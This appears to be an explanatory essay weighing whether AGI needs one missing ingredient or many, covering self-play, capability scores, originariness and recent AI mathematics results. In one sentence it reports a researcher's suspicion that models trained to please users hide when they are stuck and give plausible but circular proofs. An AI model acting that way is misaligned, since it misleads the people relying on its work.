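An optimist can reply that strong versions usually start as weak ones. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero used none, and AlphaZero dropped more Go-specific tricks and also learned two other games. Self-play for language models is also improving quickly. R-Zero, published in August 2025, typically stalled after three rounds. By April 2026, the Stanford system was still improving after well over a hundred. The tasks and the size of a round differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but researchers have found ways around some of the early failures.

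Most of that progress came from new ideas, such as penalising repeated questions or adding a Guide, with scale playing a smaller part. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but random noise would have earned the highest reward, so they tried several others before choosing one. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models alone won't fix the problem. In their experiments, the amount a solver could learn from the same data rose with the solver's size up to a point, then fell. The reply therefore answers Benson-Tilsen only if new ideas keep coming at this pace, and nobody knows how many more the strongest form of self-play would require.

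Five good rounds can't show whether a system will keep growing. In the Stanford experiment without the Guide, the proposer's decline became obvious only after about four million attempts, and five rounds of that experiment come to fewer than 300,000. The fitted curves couldn't have shown unlimited improvement either, because the formula for the Stanford curve has a built-in ceiling and the one for the small networks has a floor. Testing whether the limits move would be more informative. If the Stanford method went from solving two-thirds of its problems to nearly all of them with a larger model and no new techniques, that would be good evidence of growth. Bailey and colleagues kept the model's size fixed, so they haven't tested this.

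An even better sign would be a system that moved to a new kind of task without researchers designing a new reward for it. Most successes so far depend on a tool like Python or Lean to check the answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains why self-play is hard without such a checker. If nobody can tell whether the solver succeeded, the proposer has no way to aim for the right difficulty, and it may swing between trivial problems and hopeless ones. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, because people often learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own answers imperfectly.

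## What researchers say is missing, and how one weak part limits the whole

Self-play also matters to people who think something else is missing. Demis Hassabis regards AlphaZero and its relatives as the best work so far on continual learning, which he said in January 2026 was still unsolved. He told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* that it is not yet known whether the same methods will work outside games.

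### The lists

In that interview Hassabis said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. His examples were continual learning, better memory, better long-term planning and more efficient use of the context window, the text a model can take in at once. He later said world models would be essential too. A world model lets a system predict how its surroundings will change and what effects its own actions will have, and he thinks long-term planning in the real world requires one. His definition of AGI also includes physical skill, which he said robots were still far from having.

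One or two breakthroughs would therefore have to supply five ingredients, plus robotics. Either Hassabis expects one breakthrough to supply several ingredients, or "one or two" was only a rough guess. The website Stellar Moments, summarising his Bloomberg interview, quotes a looser estimate of one or two, or maybe a small handful, but "less than five".

Hassabis left open the possibility that scaling, which means making current systems larger and giving them more data and computing power, would be enough to reach AGI. If pushed, he said, he would bet on needing new ideas as well. He was sure that large models like today's would be a key component of AGI, and he rejected the view, which he attributed to Yann LeCun, that they are a dead end.

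LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start a company, AMI Labs. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes what he wants to build. Many video models predict individual pixels. LeCun's world model would instead compress images and sound into an abstract description, leave out unimportant detail, and predict how that description will change. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and apply the lessons elsewhere. A robot using an early version moved objects it had never seen before. The article describes these as separate bets, one on world models and one on learning by trial and error, so LeCun's plan needs two ingredients, although he is best known for one.

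Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that the most basic fault of current models is that they generalise much worse than people do. To generalise is to apply what you have learned to cases unlike the ones you learned from. He thinks the field has moved from an age of scaling "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as Transformer quotes him.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believes LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to the introduction to Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The figure is an impression, not a measurement. Sutton co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He argues that because the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, an agent's knowledge will be approximate and need continual correction.

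Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which lists several remaining barriers. Because 33 people agreed on that list, it is an imperfect guide to his own views. In 2019, he and Ernest Davis argued that recognising statistical patterns isn't enough to reliably combine familiar ideas in new ways, as Bakshi recounts in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026).

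| Who | What is missing | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Continual learning, memory, efficient context windows, long-term planning, world models | January 2026 |
| Karpathy | More intelligence, better handling of images and sound, computer use, continual learning | October 2025 |
| LeCun | World models, and a system that learns by acting | 2025 |
| Sutskever | Generalisation | November 2025 |
| Sutton | Continual learning from an agent's own experience | Undated podcast |
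| Marcus and 32 co-authors | Abstract reasoning, intuitive physics, spatial memory, factual reliability, continual learning | October 2025 |

Many other researchers doubt that scaling is enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran a survey for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before GPT-5 came out, and some may have changed their minds. The result also doesn't show how many new ideas they thought necessary. People also use the word "scaling" differently. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he includes innovation in the term, so he and a respondent who rejected scaling might expect much the same research to succeed.

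### When two ingredients are missing

Suppose Hassabis is right that AGI requires continual learning, LeCun is right that it requires a world model, and current systems have neither. Adding only one of them would not produce AGI, because the system would still lack the other.

A system that kept learning from experience might build its own world model, so continual learning and world models might not need separate solutions. Someone who sees these lists and still says "we just need continual learning" has to argue that it will produce a world model and every other necessary item.

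Two people could also name different ingredients as sufficient for AGI and both be right. Larger models and new designs, for example, might be alternative routes to it. Neither would then be necessary, so a sceptic couldn't argue for a long delay just because one of them was missing.

### One ingredient under several names

The lists may overlap more than they appear to in the table. Hassabis wants a context window that keeps only the important things, which is also much of what people want from memory. Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, noticed that Hassabis sometimes seems to say "long-term memory" when he means continual learning. So three of his ingredients, the context window, memory and continual learning, could be parts of one problem. Sutton objects to the phrase "continual learning" because, in his view, all learning is continual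 and only the AI field would treat it as a special kind.

According to Transformer, critics of scaling share a belief that human minds have some basic element of intelligence that training on text can't recreate. One candidate is the ability to learn from little experience. The article's author qualified for a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and its cars still occasionally drive in circles for no clear reason. Generalisation is closely related, because a learner that applies each lesson widely needs fewer lessons. A world model would also help, because the learner could use it to predict the results of actions without taking them.

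If all these are one ingredient, the case for "we just need X" looks stronger, since X would deal with most of the lists at once, but X also becomes very broad. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that, for him, learning is "synonymous with intelligence". On that view, "we just need learning" means little more than "we just need intelligence". Learning in this sense would certainly be sufficient for AGI, but nobody can estimate from current research when it will arrive. You can estimate a date for a narrow ingredient, such as a larger context window, but have little reason to think AGI will follow. Someone who switches between the broad and narrow meanings of X can make it seem both sufficient for AGI and possible to date.

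*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent research, divides the gaps more finely, into five linked groups: tracking the state of things over time, pursuing goals, monitoring oneself, dealing with an environment, and learning. Even the first group contains several problems. Developers have built many systems that store and retrieve old information, but models still don't reliably revise their conclusions when new evidence contradicts them. The survey also found that models that get better at changing their conclusions often get worse at keeping correct ones.

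Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, began with 30 candidate requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and merged them into 23. He argues that nobody can define one field's requirements in terms of another's, so no single technical advance can produce AGI. His argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. You can't define good exam results in terms of sleep, but sleeping better may still improve them. One advance in learning might similarly help an AI satisfy requirements from all four fields, even if they are defined in different terms. Bakshi supports only six of the 23 in depth and says that some may reduce to others.

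The number of ingredients therefore depends heavily on who is counting. Testing whether improving one ability improves the others would be more informative, and it requires measuring each ability separately.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* attempts to do so. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Hendrycks, Khoja and colleagues took from it the ten abilities that Khoja and Hiscott used in their forecast. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system must score all 100 to count as AGI.

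| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
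| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

People do the marking by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task and give examples, but didn't publish a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it also means two examiners could reach different totals.

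GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. If those three never improved, the total could not exceed 77, even with perfect scores on everything else. A forecaster who extended the line from 27 through 57 would miss this limit. The scores also suggest that the missing abilities are at least partly separate, since reasoning rose from zero to seven while memory storage stayed at zero. However, two models from one company are weak evidence, and the scoring is coarse.

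The total is now well out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much newer models were available. Tests of single abilities give some idea of what has changed. GPT-5 earned only one of four points for visual working memory. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored between 96% and 100% on tests of spatial working memory, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 48% and 73%. These tests cover only a small part of the ten abilities, so they can't provide a new total.

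Researchers also question what the score measures. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the research on testing it in people, so borrowing from that research is a step forward. But a test that works on people may not work on a machine. Someone who can repeat a long list of numbers probably does well at other mental tasks too, whereas a model might excel at that task and do poorly on the others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that giving everyone the same standardised test makes the procedure repeatable but doesn't prove that the test measures the same ability in an AI system.

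The choice of points is debatable as well. Moving a mouse pointer quickly earns one point, the same as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd noted that models were still weaker than human experts at novel research and leading a company, neither of which is among the ten abilities.

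### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total score could be misleading. A model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%, but it would have a kind of amnesia and be unable to do many things. They recommend publishing all ten scores. Khoja and Hiscott's threshold of 95% would exclude that model, but it would still admit one with slightly more than half marks for memory storage and full marks for everything else.

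In an average, ten extra points for mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory. In many jobs, strength in one skill doesn't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a bookkeeper's assistant has to complete ten steps to close the month's accounts and gets each step right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Perfecting one step raises that only to 0.9^9, or about 39%, while raising all ten steps to 95% gives about 60%.

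The same arithmetic can also support the optimist's case. If nine steps work 99% of the time and the tenth works only 10% of the time, the assistant succeeds about 9% of the time. Raising the tenth step to 99% increases that to about 90%. So adding one missing ingredient can make a large difference, but only when everything else is already very good. The 35% figure also assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them, so an assistant that checked its work would do better.

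In an extreme case, a system is only as capable as its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power a single defective part can limit. By this rule, GPT-5 scores 0% because of its memory storage. Perfecting memory storage would raise it only to 30%, where speed is the next limit. Perfecting speed as well would raise it to 40%, where it would stay until developers had improved working memory, memory retrieval and vision. The rule is too strict for most purposes, since GPT-5 was useful despite its zero. But it explains how someone can fix the most conspicuous fault and then be limited by another.

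Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that covers the whole range between an ordinary average and the weakest-part rule. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, it is

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. Near zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity only the weakest score matters. Fourati averages the results from *p* = 1 down to *p* = −1. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published total.)

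His measure is also very sensitive to a single improvement. He imagined a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage rose from 0% to 30% while everything else stayed the same, and its score increased substantially. With the published scores, the ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would jump from 0% to 54%. The same change could therefore support an optimist who cites the geometric mean or a sceptic who cites the average.

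The geometric mean exaggerates the effect of a weak score here, because a single zero makes the overall score zero regardless of the other nine. Fourati avoids this by replacing zero with a very small number, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%, but that score depends on the number he chooses. He also points out that his final scores are close to the models' results on some difficult reasoning tests, but a couple of similar percentages from tests with different scales are not much support.

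### When strong parts cover for weak ones

Fourati argues that weak abilities hold back strong ones, citing research that poor working memory limits people's reasoning. But GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics while scoring four out of ten for working memory and zero for memory storage. Few people could have such a profile. An AI system evidently doesn't need its abilities in the same proportions as a person, and it can sometimes use a strong ability in place of a weak one, just as LLMs use a calculator to multiply.

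Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". A developer can put all of a company's code into a model's context window because the model can't remember it from the day before. A model that gets facts wrong can look them up. The researchers say such methods make a system look more general than it is and can lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive. They also say that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

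External memory can still help a great deal. *Cognis* (2026) describes a system that stores conversations outside the model and retrieves the relevant parts. GPT-5, the model that scored zero for memory storage, used this system to correctly answer 90.6% of the questions in LongMemEval, a test of memory for past conversations. It got 93.6% right when a fact had changed since the user first mentioned it, and 84.2% when it had to combine several conversations. The system's developers ran the test themselves and had another AI model mark the answers, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

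This would let the bookkeeper handle the client who closes its books in June, and probably the client who later moves the date. LongMemEval doesn't test whether an assistant can work out what three corrected invoices had in common and apply the lesson to a fourth. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test for the underlying ability, so they would not accept well-organized notes as a full replacement for learning. An employer may not care about the difference if the accounts are right. Stored notes could therefore help produce the kind of agent Karpathy would hire as an intern, even if the underlying model still scored close to zero for memory storage.

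## Gaps nobody has named, and what would prove the critics wrong

Somebody points out that LLMs forget, and somebody else gets round the problem by storing notes outside the model. This is a typical response to a known weakness. Benson-Tilsen and Demski had several exchanges like this in their 2025 debate, and one listener drew a discouraging conclusion.

### The whack-a-mole argument

The listener was Mateusz, whose argument Demski retells in the written debate with Tsvi. It comes from discussions of AI safety. A pessimist describes one way that a superhuman AI could kill everyone, an optimist suggests a remedy, and the pessimist describes another way. After several rounds, the pessimist points to the pattern and argues that even if every remedy works, there will be some further danger that nobody has thought of, and one is enough to kill everyone.

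Mateusz thought the same pattern applied to forecasts. Benson-Tilsen can name a shortcoming of LLMs and Demski can suggest a plausible fix, but at some point Demski should expect shortcomings that nobody has put into words. A confident forecast of superhuman AI would then need an understanding of intelligence that also covers those. This argument is harder to answer than a list of missing ingredients, because nobody can propose a fix for a shortcoming that hasn't been described.

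Demski replied that the two games have different rules. Safety researchers may get only one chance with a superhuman AI, but capability researchers whose system fails can try again as often as they like. They don't need a general theory. They can keep hitting moles until there are none left. (He also thought AI might soon be good enough to take over the mallet.)

This is a good answer to the claim that AGI needs a complete theory first. It does much less to show when AGI will arrive, because every retry takes time. Suppose that fixing a gap takes a year, and that after each fix the system has probability *q* of failing for some other reason. The expected total is 1/(1 − *q*) years, which is two years if *q* is 0.5 and ten if *q* is 0.9. Researchers can retry without limit in both cases. To conclude that AGI will arrive soon, Demski also needs *q* to be low or the fixes to be quick, and the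 ability to retry is not evidence for either.

Companies can work on several known gaps at once, but they can't start on a gap that hasn't shown up yet, and some will show up late. If an agent goes wrong only after six months on a project, its developers see the results of two rounds of attempts a year, however many copies they run. Retries also cost money, and Demski himself expected the money for scaling to run out around 2028.

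A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's 2023 post gave a reason to think that *q* is low. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so it can have faced only a limited number of hard, independent obstacles. Benson-Tilsen agreed that evolution was very inefficient but denied that it was simply brute force, because it searched many dimensions of design at once. The commenter's point shows that the number of obstacles is finite, but not how many remain.

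### Ideas worked out and ideas copied

Demski suspected that Benson-Tilsen had one big shortcoming in mind, which Benson-Tilsen calls a lack of "originariness", rather than a long series of separate gaps.

You gain an idea originarily if you work it out yourself, and non-originarily if, for example, you copy it. The idea doesn't have to be new to the world, so a schoolgirl who reinvents a theorem from ancient Greece has gained it originarily. Benson-Tilsen thinks children do most of their learning this way. A child forms the idea of a chair largely alone and then finds out that other people call it "chair". He says LLMs don't learn this way, and that when we ask whether AGI is coming, we are really asking whether a system can.

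Some of the best evidence for his view came from Demski, who had used LLMs to study category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. They were excellent interactive textbooks, and he found no flaw in their explanations. But they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply the same ideas in a slightly unusual way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the result typically looked plausible but somewhere assumed what it was meant to prove. Newer models still did this, and their errors were harder to spot. Demski suspected that much of the trouble came from training models to give people what they ask for, which makes them less likely to say when they are stuck. That training problem would be much easier to fix than an inability to form ideas.

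Benson-Tilsen rests so much on originariness that he too has named a single ingredient. His sceptical version of the argument works only if originariness is both necessary for AGI and far away. He uses the term so broadly that it comes close to meaning general intelligence, which makes it necessary almost by definition. But that breadth also makes it very hard to say when originariness will arrive, as with Hassabis's "learning".

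Commenters also doubted that a very capable system would need much of it. One argued that people rarely invent powerful new concepts, and that a skilful user of the ones already in books could go far beyond human level. Another thought creativity mostly meant combining existing concepts, which clever people do faster and with better materials. Benson-Tilsen replied that differences between adults reveal little about this, because nearly every child already has nearly everything that matters.

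### Can anyone test for it?

Demski's worry about shifting definitions of creativity also applies to originariness. The term concerns how a system got an idea, which we can't tell from its answers alone. An LLM was trained on so much text that it could have copied almost anything it says.

People who expected AGI soon therefore asked Benson-Tilsen to name something specific that AI wouldn't be able to do. He found the request frustrating. Suppose he predicts that no model will match today's LLMs after training on far less text. Somebody could train a small model on the internal signals of a large one and announce that it had used hardly any text. That would meet his condition without demonstrating efficient learning, and if he objected, people would accuse him of changing his criteria. He added that developers train models on short, clear tasks with easily checked answers, which are also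 the tasks that most impress observers. He also pointed out that people routinely rely on judgements they can't define precisely, as when a court decides what a defendant intended.

If only the critic can say whether a model "really" understands, the critic's forecast can never be proved wrong. Courts also judge intent without a formula, but the judge isn't one of the parties. Benson-Tilsen did eventually give some conditions that other people could apply.

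He would think AGI was substantially nearer if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate, in a field that needs them. One useful definition wouldn't be enough. He noted that he could write a short program that prints thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which everything with property P also has property Q", and a few would probably be new and useful. He would have been impressed if an LLM had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature.

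Benson-Tilsen also suggested an experiment in which researchers would remove every mention of angular momentum from a model's training text, leave in the rest of mechanics, and then give the model some examples and time to think. Angular momentum measures how much rotation a body has. It stays constant if nothing twists the body, which is why a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. If the model could answer questions about angular momentum correctly, he would be surprised and impressed.

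One commenter expected a reasoning model of the near future to pass the test, and thought that after enough problems it would notice that **r** × **p** kept turning up. This is the formula for angular momentum, where **r** is a body's position, **p** is its momentum, and × is the cross product. Benson-Tilsen then found that people had studied angular momentum in detail well before anyone had explicitly developed the cross product, which made it unclear whether researchers should remove the cross product too. If they leave it in, they give the model part of the idea. If they remove it along with everything built on it, they may be asking the model to do more than any one physicist ever did. He concluded that his example was underspecified and confused, and that most concepts are spread out over a long stretch of intellectual history.

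Hassabis's general relativity test avoids part of this problem because its 1911 cut-off determines what to remove. But Einstein had published one of the theory's central ideas in 1907, so people could still dispute how much the model had worked out itself.

Another commenter proposed a much stricter test, in which a system would learn mathematics from the basic axioms, without any human proofs, and then solve competition problems. Benson-Tilsen said this would be "really crazy to see" and that he was tempted to use it as his standard example.

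### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Complete solutions were claimed for 63% of the 372 groups, or about one in 17 of the problems tried, and solutions to special cases for another 27%. About 42% of the groups came with a complete, computer-checkable proof in Lean.

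The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function. The spacing of the prime numbers depends on this function's zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero. All the zeros still in question lie in a strip where one coordinate, the real part, is between 0 and 1. The Riemann Hypothesis is that they all lie exactly on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver at the edge of the strip that gets thinner the further up you go. The new paper proves that there are no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

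Demski's 2025 complaint now looks badly out of date. He kept finding proofs that assumed their own conclusions, but Lean rejects such proofs, so well over a hundred of these results can't have that fault. Benson-Tilsen's evidence is also weaker, because he cited the models' poor performance on truly novel problems, and nobody had previously solved these.

### Theorems and concepts

But Benson-Tilsen's condition was about new concepts, and a proof may not need any. In the live debate, an attendee, TJ, suggested that LLMs might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. In principle, a proof of any theorem is a long chain of permitted steps starting from what mathematicians already accept. People usually need new concepts to find the chain because there are far too many possible steps to try. A machine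 that searches faster, or knows every existing technique, may need fewer new concepts.

It would be unfair to call this distinction a new goalpost, because Benson-Tilsen had set his condition in the comments years earlier. Before the release, he had also predicted that AIs would do very impressive things on problems he called "highly algebraic", meaning those that mostly need skilful manipulation of existing concepts. He expected AIs to find it much harder to invent concepts, use those to build further concepts, and so on. But he admitted that he could misjudge how algebraic a particular problem was. This weakens his position, because a critic can call any problem algebraic once an AI has solved it.

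Mathematicians make a similar distinction for their own reasons. In June, The Washington Post (2026) quoted Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, who expected human mathematicians to emphasize work such as creating techniques and definitions more. After OpenAI's earlier claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, 28 Fields medallists warned in a letter that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

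The October papers do contain some new techniques. The one on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers in a range have some property, such as being prime. But according to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) notes that the paper also builds on earlier techniques by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł. Another paper is about whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof takes an inventive route that avoids having to define them, but it relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

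An earlier result may be closer to what Benson-Tilsen had in mind. In May 2026 an AI model made progress on a Paul Erdős problem about points a fixed distance apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, other important problems had been solved with related techniques, and within weeks human mathematicians had improved on the model's result. Finding new analogies is one of the abilities Benson-Tilsen said LLMs lacked, and this looks like a good one, though the ideas themselves already existed.

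He had allowed for cases like this in a later comment, where he accepted that AIs might form concepts in an impoverished or partial way, and might occasionally form new ones, especially where feedback comes quickly. He would still be surprised if AIs formed many concepts that people found as interesting and useful as human ones. Nothing known about the October release clearly meets that condition. Whether an AI has met it would be easier to judge if mathematicians started using its definitions in papers on other subjects, as they use the standard notions of curvature, but a new definition can take years to catch on.

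### What mathematicians have and haven't checked

The zeta result has had the closest attention. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes it as unusual among recent AI proofs because human experts have worked through it. In October, Dunn said he believed a second manuscript's proof of a weaker version, with 11/12 in place of 7/8, was correct, although he and others were still reviewing it.

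OpenAI withdrew three other papers the next day because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 more, according to a Retraction Watch count cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues consider that many repairs normal for research at this level. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the papers to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop, and that another mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A paper like that could contain a useful concept that nobody has noticed.

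A Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows, but people still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they care about. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had done this for the whole collection, although the zeta statement is only nine lines long and leaves little room for a mistake. The code can also prove the right theorem with a different argument from the paper's. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written one (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but anyone who studies the paper to learn how the model solved the problem may be studying the wrong argument.

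How the model arrived at its results matters even more for the question of originariness, and OpenAI has released little about that. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can replicate them. The zeta result, the most impressive of the papers, didn't follow the standard procedure, so its origin is among the least clear. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. If most of those seem to need new concepts, Benson-Tilsen's view would look much stronger.

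Some mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the questions, because those questions were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. Choosing a good question is closer to inventing a concept than answering one is. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. Unless outsiders know what material a model had access to, they can't judge whether it worked out an idea itself.

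### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann Hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several checking programs. If all the zeros lie at 1/2, none lie above 7/8, so the theorem OpenAI announced in October is true even if OpenAI's argument for it is wrong.

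This proof is harder to dismiss as algebraic after the fact, because a leading mathematician had said beforehand what it would take. In March, Terence Tao told Patel that mathematicians were "pretty sure" a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. If he was right, the proof contains one of the two, whether a person or a machine found it.

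It isn't yet clear how much of that was Claude's work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes Alpöge as saying that he had Claude combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of them already new, and guided it to the right comparison with the real problem. Then Claude "far outpaced" him. He was astonished, for example, by its suggestion of how long a chain of certain transformations the proof should use. On this account, Alpöge supplied much of the initial direction and Claude supplied dozens of surprising steps, some of which may well count as its own ideas. But Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he published code instead of a conventional paper. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not say how much of Alpöge's success with AI came from his skill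 and how much from better models and more computing power. Mathematicians expect to spend months working out which ideas the proof contains, and until they do, nobody can say whether it includes the kind of concept Benson-Tilsen asked for.

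## When one addition has been enough, and when it has not

The best arguments that a single ingredient could be enough for AGI start from the fact that people have formed new concepts for thousands of years, with a brain that nobody designed. That is true whether or not Claude formed any new concepts while working out its proof.

### What evolution managed without a plan

The commenter who told Benson-Tilsen that evolution can have faced only a limited number of hard obstacles also argued that evolution sets an upper limit on how difficult AGI can be. Mutation and selection produced a general intelligence that fits inside a skull and uses less power than most incandescent bulbs. Researchers can plan ahead, borrow each other's ideas and abandon a bad design, so they should need far less time. The commenter thought LLMs supported this, because they had overcome some of the obstacles, perhaps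 the easier ones, with a tiny fraction of the resources evolution used.

Carl Shulman and Ajeya Cotra, who both study how soon advanced AI might arrive, have considered a more literal version of the argument, in which developers with enough computing power could run an artificial evolution until it produced an AGI. Computing power would then be the missing ingredient, and developers wouldn't need to know how intelligence works.

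Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that this would work eventually, but he expects early attempts to produce almost nothing. The simulated creatures would never get far beyond the abilities that the programmers had built in. Researchers could simulate physics in more detail or try many different worlds, but both would require much more computing power. A shortcut such as replacing chemistry with a menu of forty body parts would save a great deal of computation, but no creature could then evolve a part that wasn't on the menu.

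He also points out that natural evolution took a very long time, and that much of it had to happen in sequence because each generation must live and reproduce before the next can build on it. More computers can simulate more creatures at once, but they don't shorten this sequence. He says there are probably clever ways to shorten it, but finding them would be the kind of conceptual progress he thinks is still missing.

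The limit is real but very loose, since over three billion years of trial and error across a whole planet is compatible with AGI in three years or in three hundred. The commenter guessed that people would need "decades or centuries at the most", and Benson-Tilsen did not dispute that.

The last few million years of evolution offer better support for the optimists. Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and only humans went on to build rockets. Evidently, a fairly small change can make an enormous difference to a brain that already has nearly everything else.

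### A learning method nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs don't have it. He thinks it is mostly in the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes believes it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything it knows. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, which must also specify the rest of the body, so the instructions for this learning method can't be very long. Yet the same method let people invent farming, science and computers, none of which they had needed on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the six layers do, but no simulation based on them can do anything like what a brain does.

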